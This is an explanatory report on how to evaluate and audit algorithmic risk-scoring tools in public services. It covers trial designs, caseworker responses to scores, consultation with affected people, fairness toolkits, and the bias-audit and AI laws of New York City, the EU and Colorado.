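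A pilot provides much less evidence about whether the model improved anything. Suppose wrong payments fall from 8 to 6 percent in the pilot office, but the government shortens the application form in the same month and wrong payments in the other offices fall from 8 to 6.2 percent. The model then accounts for at most about 0.2 percentage points of the drop. An office that volunteers for a pilot may also have unusually motivated staff.

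If staff see a flag only for people who score above a threshold, the office can compare people just above it with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the flag, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably an effect of the flag. Researchers used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study a system that warns Wisconsin schools about pupils at risk of dropping out, and found weak effects or none. The method doesn't measure the flag's effect on people far from the threshold. In the benefits office, they would include the applicants with the highest scores, whom investigators are most likely to treat harshly.

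### Randomised trials by clinic or office

The most convincing test is to randomly assign some offices to receive the scores and others to work without them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a trial, which randomizes caregivers rather than patients, the best way to show that a model is safe to deploy. If applicants were randomized instead, each caseworker would see scores for about half of them and might start to notice the same warning signs in the other half, which would make the two groups too similar.

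Randomising whole offices makes the trial less precise, because applicants at one office have a lot in common, including the people who decide their cases. The number of independent applicants to which a trial is equivalent is roughly

number of applicants / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of applicants per office and ρ is the share of all variation that lies between offices. With 20 offices, 200 applicants in each and a ρ of 0.02, 4,000 applicants are worth only about 800. If the same 4,000 came from 80 offices with 50 each, they would be worth about 2,000. Adding offices therefore helps much more than running the trial for longer in the same ones.

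The offices also need to measure the outcome in the same way. If the offices with scores send out more investigators, they will find more wrong payments even if the scores are useless. An independent team should check a random sample of claims in every office and record how long applicants wait, how many withdraw and how many appeal. An organisation that plans to introduce the model everywhere can draw lots for the order in which offices receive it and use the later ones as a comparison.

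Very few models have gone through such a test. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for evidence on 1,357 AI medical devices that the US regulator had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5 percent were linked to a registered trial that followed new patients, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). The study covered many kinds of device and relied partly on automated searches, which may have missed some trials.

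### The Georgia State advising trial

One of the largest trials involving a prediction tool tested extra advising for university students, and people often cite only its best result. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* covers about 10,000 students at 11 US universities, all of whom had low incomes or were the first in their family to attend. Half were randomly assigned an extra adviser, who helped them plan their degree, used an alert system to spot those in trouble and contacted students without waiting to be asked.

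After six years, 70 percent of students in each group had graduated. At Georgia State University, which led the project, the rate was 68 percent with the programme and 61 percent without it. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about an 18 percent chance of a difference this statistically significant at one or more of the 11 universities. Georgia State's result is more believable because it continued the programme after the others stopped at three years. But it is weak evidence that the same programme would work elsewhere.

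The trial also can't show how much the alerts contributed. Most of the extra advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far fewer than an ordinary adviser has, so students might have done as well with the advisers alone. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of the advisers' own contribution in the records of 5,269 meetings at Georgia State. It tested whether an adviser's action, such as sending a student to career counselling, was related to the student's later results even among students who looked alike in the university's data. If so, the adviser may have used information that was not available to an algorithm using those data.

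By this test, about two-thirds of the advisers' actions may have drawn on such knowledge. Advisers' notes mention money troubles, family circumstances and career plans. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that the test is necessary but not sufficient, since an action can also be related to later results because it changed them. The old risk scores were also unavailable. Advisers may account for much of the benefit, so a university that bought only the software would be taking a risk.

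At Georgia State, Black students' graduation rate was 15 percentage points higher with the programme, while other students' rate was barely higher. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students may have benefited because they received more advising. But they averaged 23.3 contacts with advisers over four years, compared with 21.2 for other students, and that difference seems too small to explain the whole result.

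Three trials in child protection tested risk scores more directly. In *Better Together?* (2025), child injuries fell by 29 percent when workers had access to an algorithm. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score along with the usual file. More of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, and fewer children were reported again for maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Both trials are encouraging, but the injury figure is stronger evidence because new reports are an imperfect proxy for harm, and part of the fall in reports could come from children no longer living at home. The third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, had smaller effects, and recordings of staff meetings help explain why.

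### How staff respond to scores

Douglas County randomly assigned some of its caseworker teams to see a risk score when deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports for an average of 12 minutes each. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Teams with access to the score were told to look at it only after reaching a first decision.

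When the score matched the teams' decision, they noted it and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20, but the teams never discussed these percentages. When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually explained it away. Across all the transcripts, scores changed only two decisions.

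The caseworkers had some good reasons. The model used 460 inputs but nothing from the new report itself, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. The caseworkers also misunderstood the model, for example by assuming that it used parents' criminal records. Reports that arrived after 5 pm had no score, because the software ran once a day and did not go back to them. A short pilot would have revealed this gap.

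In both of the changed decisions, a high score persuaded the team to investigate a report it had meant to dismiss. In the wider trial, teams with scores likewise investigated slightly more high-risk cases but did not dismiss more low-risk ones. This makes sense, since a caseworker has more to fear from wrongly ignoring a high score than from investigating needlessly. A benefits office that expects its model to spare honest applicants should therefore check that low scores lead to fewer investigations.

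Eiermann and colleagues caution that their evidence comes from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and that people may behave differently on camera. But other evidence also shows staff disregarding or working around tools. In a large Swiss trial, caseworkers at job centres mostly ignored a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites studies of child welfare workers who overrode scores they thought were wrong, or altered what they entered to get a different score. Developers later retrain the model on records that include these altered entries.

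Staff do not necessarily make better decisions by following the scores closely. In *Better Together?*, workers directed investigations towards children in greater danger whatever their score, apparently by paying closer attention to other information the algorithm emphasised. A trial should therefore evaluate a model by what happens to people rather than by how often staff agree with it.

People in different places can also respond differently to the same score, as rural and urban judges did in Kentucky. Suppose a rural county with 900 white and 100 Black defendants releases an extra 20 percent of each group, and a city with 500 of each releases an extra 5 percent. Across both places, the release rate rises by 14.6 percentage points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants. A pilot in either place alone would show no racial gap in the increase. A trial has to include the different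 kinds of office that will use the model, compare how each responds, and report the combined effect on each group.

### Asking the people affected

An organisation's staff are poor judges of how the people it scores will see a model. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human official to decide on their benefits and getting a faster decision from an AI system with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongly rejecting them. People receiving benefits were more reluctant to accept the AI system than other participants.

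The researchers also asked benefit recipients and people without benefits to guess each other's answers. People without benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. Recipients guessed the other group's answers more accurately. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised their trust only slightly.

The choices were hypothetical, and distrust of a system does not prove that it does harm. But the results are a reason not to rely on opinion polls. About a fifth of the US sample received benefits. If 60 percent of other people accepted a system and only 30 percent of recipients did, a poll would show 54 percent support even though most recipients, the people subject to the system, rejected it.

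Interviews and workshops can reveal more than surveys because people can raise problems that nobody thought to ask about. The benefits office could invite people it has investigated, including some whose claims were in order, and go through the process with them step by step. It could ask what they thought when the letter arrived, which documents were hard to get, whom they asked for help, and how much time and money it took. It could then show them the model's inputs and ask what each might mean in their lives.

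A woman might explain that she moved three times in a year to escape a violent partner, moves that the model treats as a sign of a doubtful claim. A man might say that the investigator questioned his landlord, who then refused to renew the lease. Others might have withdrawn valid claims because they feared a home visit. The office's database would record these events as changes of address, a completed investigation and withdrawn applications. It would record none of them as errors, and it might list the withdrawn applications as money saved.

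Patients and applicants can also reveal what an organisation has failed to explain. The team that tested the kidney model found that patients did not know how doctors would use it in their care, and considered such concerns when designing the user interface.

Interviews and surveys have serious limits. Twenty interviews can show that a harm exists but not how common it is, and the people who take part may not be typical. In the university advising trial, only about a tenth of students answered the surveys, and women and successful students were more likely to do so. Respondents who had an extra adviser were clearly more satisfied with the advice they received, but across the 11 universities, students with an extra adviser were no more likely to graduate. People can be pleased with a service that does not achieve its aim, and they may not know that a model has harmed them.

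People with the most to lose may also avoid interviews, particularly if they think their caseworker will see their answers. An outside interviewer, payment for their time and a promise to keep their answers out of the case files can help. People who never applied are harder to find, and the office may have to reach them through food banks, debt advisers or migrant groups.

Consultation does little good if the office has already signed the contract or if nobody has to respond to it. Amsterdam's advisory committee of welfare recipients opposed the city's model more than a year before the pilot, and the city went ahead anyway. The office can take what people tell it more seriously by finding a way to measure it. If several people say they nearly withdrew a claim when they heard about an investigation, the trial should compare withdrawals in offices with and without the model, and someone should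 phone a sample of those who withdrew to ask why.

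## Who carries out the review, what the law requires and what becomes of the findings

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could object to the city's model but could not stop it. A review is of little use unless its results reach someone with the power to stop the model. Reviewers also need access to the right records, and different people usually carry out reviews at different times.

### The stages of a review

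The first stage is an impact assessment, a written account of what the model is for, whom it could harm and what the organisation will do about those harms. The team that wants the model usually writes the assessment, ideally with front-line staff and some of the people affected, before anyone signs a contract. They need a full description of the decision the model will be used for, but not much data.

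Eticas, the organisation that audited the Latin American child-welfare model, assessed a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs. It recommended balancing men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that such fixes cost little early in a system's development and become expensive after launch. But an assessment covers only the harms that somebody thinks of, and a team that has just won a budget for a model seldom decides against building it. A framework from NIST, the US standards institute, at least calls for an explicit decision on whether to go ahead.

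The second stage is an internal audit, in which employees who did not build the model test it before launch. They can usually see the training data, the code and individual case files, which is more than most outsiders can see. They need the authority to delay the launch and a manager who isn't responsible for meeting its deadline. Rotterdam's code contained a script for detecting bias, but nobody ran it. In Amsterdam, a senior official stopped the pilot after seeing the city's own results. Internal auditors tend to miss assumptions that everyone in the organisation shares, such as the assumption that a recorded overpayment is a wrong payment.

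Outside auditors are less likely to share these assumptions, but what they can find depends on what they are allowed to see:

| What the auditor can see | Checks this allows |
|---|---|
| Scores for cases the auditor submits | Changing one input and rescoring, or submitting the same case twice |
| Scores and groups of real applicants | Selection rates by group, subgroup and position |
| Recorded outcomes as well | Error rates and calibration |
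| Training data and the reasons for choosing the target | Label bias, missing outcomes and proxy variables |
| What staff did with each score and what happened next | Whether decisions improved |

An auditor with only the first two kinds of access can't tell whether the model predicts the wrong thing. A possible compromise would let auditors run any test they like on the developer's computers without seeing the model's settings, much as Amsterdam's officials ran the journalists' code.

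Auditors depend on documentation, which the developers have to write as they build the model. It should record the prediction target and the alternatives the developers rejected, who is missing from the data, the decision threshold, the results for each group and every version change. Documentation can't cover problems the developers never noticed, but without it an auditor may not know which version of the model was used for a decision.

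After launch, the team that runs the model has to monitor it, using live scores, staff decisions and the results of random checks. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month and expects to flag 14 percent. The monthly share will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If the office tracks six such figures and investigates whenever one moves by more than two standard errors, it will have three or four false alarms a year, compared with about one every five years if the limit is three standard errors. But in a group with only 100 applications a month, the standard error is 3.5 points, so with the three-error limit the office wouldn't investigate a rise in the flag rate until it exceeded 24 percent. Monitoring also misses outcomes that nobody records, and the hypothetical radiotherapy model's AUC would have improved while more patients died.

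Finally, someone has to repeat the audit when the model changes. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) note that a full audit can take several months, by which time the owner may want a different model. They propose that the owner tell the auditor which replacements it is considering. The auditor then uses the old model's decisions on a sample of cases to estimate the gap in selection rates between two groups and identify the replacements with the same gap. Ajarra and Basu prove that this is possible for any finite list of candidates, but not for every infinite family of models.

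This could save many repeat audits, but the gap they preserve is an absolute difference:

gap = |P(flagged | tenant) − P(flagged | homeowner)|

A model that flags 20 percent of tenants and 10 percent of homeowners has a gap of ten points. The gap is the same size if the two rates are swapped, or if they are 50 and 40 percent. An update could therefore pass a check on the size of the gap even if it reversed the bias, as happened in Amsterdam, or flagged far more people in both groups. The benefits office should also score a fixed set of past applications with both versions of the model and read the files where the results differ.

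### What toolkits calculate

Free software can do much of the arithmetic. Aequitas, developed at the University of Chicago, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, both work from a table that lists each person's group, the model's decision and the recorded outcome. Aequitas calculates selection and error rates for each group, divides them by those of a reference group and marks the ratios outside a chosen range. Fairlearn can calculate almost any measure by group. It also includes methods for changing a model, such as retraining it with a limit on the gap between groups or setting a different threshold for each group.

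For the benefits office's 500 men and 500 women, with men as the reference group and a range of 0.8 to 1.25, the results would be:

| Measure | Men | Women | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 14.0 percent | 14.0 percent | 1.00 | Pass |
| False positive rate | 7.2 percent | 12.6 percent | 1.75 | Fail |
| False discovery rate | 45.7 percent | 85.7 percent | 1.88 | Fail |
| Detection rate | 67.9 percent | 41.7 percent | 0.61 | Fail |

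The user still has to choose the groups, the measure, the reference group and the range, and seemingly trivial choices can change the result. Suppose a model detects 95 percent of cases in one group and 92 percent in another. The ratio of the detection rates is 0.97, which passes easily. But the model misses 5 percent of cases in the first group and 8 percent in the second, a ratio of 1.6, which fails.

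Neither Aequitas nor Fairlearn can show whether the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. In the child-welfare audit, Eticas used Aequitas to measure differences between groups, but found the problem with the outcome only by examining how the developers had chosen it. Using Fairlearn to set a separate threshold for each group is as much a legal decision as a technical one, because it treats people differently based on their group.

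### What practitioners do

Early studies found that people building models needed more than software. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 others. Practitioners often wanted to fix unfairness by improving their data, while researchers mostly offered them new algorithms. Some teams learned of problems only when customers complained. A year later, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners and found that work on fairness was often ad hoc and depended on a few committed individuals.

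More recent interviews suggest that testing becomes routine where the law requires it, but is then limited mainly to what the law covers. The US lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues mostly test for race and sex. Several of the data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues were stricter about accuracy than about whether the target was valid. These are small samples from different fields, so the comparison is only suggestive.

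Full audits are much rarer than tests. In a 2022 survey cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, only 37 percent of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also searched for independent audits and assessments of systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in the past decade, or roughly ten to fifteen by a stricter definition, and no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone.

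The count may be too low, since audits can be hard to find. It also comes from people with an interest in the answer, as Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. Even if they missed half of the published audits, there would be fewer than forty.

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas also carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency. The assessors do not count these as audits. The systems included landslide warnings in Rwanda and crop mapping in India. The developers willingly shared code and data, and the assessors found something to improve in every system. Teams received no certificate, advantage in bidding for contracts or better funding for making the improvements, so the changes depended on goodwill.

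### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent audit every year of certain automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by race, sex and the two combined. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these reports disparate impact studies rather than bias audits, because they measure only one kind of bias for a narrow set of groups.

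Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer that gives a score slightly less weight than an interview therefore needs no audit.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audit results because the city keeps no public collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Just over half the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a low one.

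Some of the audit data had little to do with real applicants. When an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data, and one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Auditors may also pool records from different jobs and employers, which can hide gaps in particular positions, as the pymetrics study showed. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

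For tools that give a score, the law bases the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers choose their own thresholds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's.

Missing information is an even bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations leave these people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s pass, and x applicants are unidentified, its selection rate must be between

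s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black pass, the highest pass rate of any group is 50 percent, and the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 0.8. If all 50 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, depending on how many of them passed and assuming the highest rate stayed at 50 percent. By this calculation, which the researchers acknowledge rests on an extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios they examined could be below 0.8. The figure would be 28 percent if the applicants whose group is unknown had the same mix of groups as the others.

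In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. When they phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department.

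The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained more money, more staff and a commissioner who favours tougher enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure only selection rates. In August 2026, another state audit found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on its own use of AI, according to McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

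### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many more of the less visible harms, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

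Developers of high-risk systems will have to identify risks before launch and keep reviewing them afterwards. They must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, check it for gaps and possible biases, and state their assumptions about what it is supposed to measure. That last duty is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a check of the proxy target. If a system keeps learning after launch, developers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort its future inputs.

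Public bodies and some private organisations, such as lenders that score individuals, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. They must describe how they will use it, which groups it could harm, who will oversee it and how those affected can complain. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that organisations must involve the affected groups only "where appropriate". The bigger weakness may be that most developers of listed systems will assess their own compliance. A developer could write that recorded overpayments measure wrong payments, and no outsider would have to agree before launch.

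### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024, which would have required reasonable care and annual impact assessments, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. The governor signed a narrower law on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

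The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives rights to individuals but does not require anyone to test for bias. An organisation must tell people when an automated output will materially influence a decision about, for example, a job, a loan, housing or public benefits. If the decision goes against them, the organisation has 30 days to explain the technology's role. People can then correct false data, though not the score itself, and ask for a review by someone with authority to change the decision. The organisation has to provide this review only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

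Developers must describe the kinds of data they used for training, the known limitations and any update likely to materially affect results. Developers and users must keep records, which can include version numbers and logs of changes, for three years. These records would help an auditor, but the law does not require an audit.

Most of these requirements might not apply to the benefits office. The law exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, though it is unclear whether the exemption covers scoring people for investigation. The law also defines an adverse outcome as losing access to something or getting materially worse terms. Under that definition, the 92 applicants who were wrongly flagged but eventually received full payment would probably have no right to an explanation.

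Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general plans to focus initially on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this plan is not binding. Existing discrimination law still applies, and courts must divide responsibility between developer and user according to fault. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, so both have a reason to look for bias.

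California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They cover fewer systems, because they apply only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, but they give people stronger rights. With some exceptions, businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

This table compares what each of the three main laws would reveal if organisations followed it:

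| Harm | New York City | EU | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proxy target | No | Possibly, because developers must state what the data measure | No |
| People missing from the records | No | Yes, if the developer looks properly | Only if the developer already knows of the gap |
| Proxy variables | Only if selection rates differ by race or sex | Possibly, through the search for bias | A person may learn what kinds of data were used |
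| Unequal error rates | No | Possibly, through testing | No |
| Gaps in particular jobs | Often not, because auditors may pool jobs | Possibly | No |
| Feedback loops | No | Yes, for systems that keep learning | No |
| False data about one person | No | Possibly, through a complaint | Yes, if the person asks after an adverse outcome |

### When an audit approves the wrong objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits can make a bad policy look respectable. An organisation makes a political choice about what to predict and turns it into a technical target. Once an auditor has checked the error rates, the organisation can present that choice to the public as certified. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", though they do not accuse auditors of hiding anything. They want audits to cover who controls the system, who can contest a decision and who bears the burdens it creates. For example,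 a model might save a benefits office money by making applicants spend more time collecting documents.

They are right about audits like New York's. A hiring tool could select people by shoe size and still get a perfect result, provided the employer adjusted for sex and race. Some auditors also claim more than their figures support. Gerchick and colleagues found one that passed tools even though data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

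But Ragnedda and Ruiu's own example, the health-cost model, is also good evidence for outside scrutiny. Outside researchers found the flaw in the model's target, and its maker then worked with them on a better target. In the child-welfare audit, reviewers also questioned the target. So the criticism applies to audits that take the objective for granted.

It is harder to show that audits change what organisations do. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that every system they examined led to useful recommendations, but they do not know whether anyone acted on the ones for the child-welfare model. An auditor should therefore return after an agreed period and record which changes the organisation made, which it refused and why.

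### Publication, independence and payment

Eticas describes three full audits but could publish only one in full, that of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system. The two that remain unpublished are the child-welfare audit and an audit of a Latin American government's system for matching jobseekers to vacancies, which had more than 25,000 people registered.

Outsiders have had to find other ways to examine these systems. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups went to court over a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives. Experts appointed through the case found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a court declared the system unconstitutional. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access, so it published its method instead.

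The published audits may be unrepresentative, because an employer with a bad result can stop using the tool or leave the report off its website. The public therefore can't use these audits to judge hiring software in general. In New York, employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old one disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, which would keep them all in one public place.

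Organisations have some good reasons for secrecy. A fraud office may not want to reveal which answers lower a score, and tables that cover only a few people can identify individuals. But the office could still publish the target, the groups tested, the error rates, the recommendations and its response to each one. The UK already asks public bodies to publish information about the purpose, data and risks of their algorithms.

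The organisation under review or its vendor pays for most audits. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a client can shop around for a favourable opinion. Gerchick and colleagues mention licensing auditors as one possible protection. A regulator could also choose the auditor and charge the organisation a fixed fee, so that the auditor would not lose work by writing a harsh report.

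Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charities to make an independent audit a condition of funding. This would suit countries where no regulator requires one. The sums involved can be large. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI through 2028 but has set aside less than 0.5% of it for oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would gain from such a rule, though that doesn't make it a bad idea, because their organisation carries out audits.

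However, a funder's involvement does not guarantee publication, as the child-welfare audit shows. Before anyone knew what the auditors would find, the funder that prompted the audit could have made its grant conditional on publishing the report by a fixed date.
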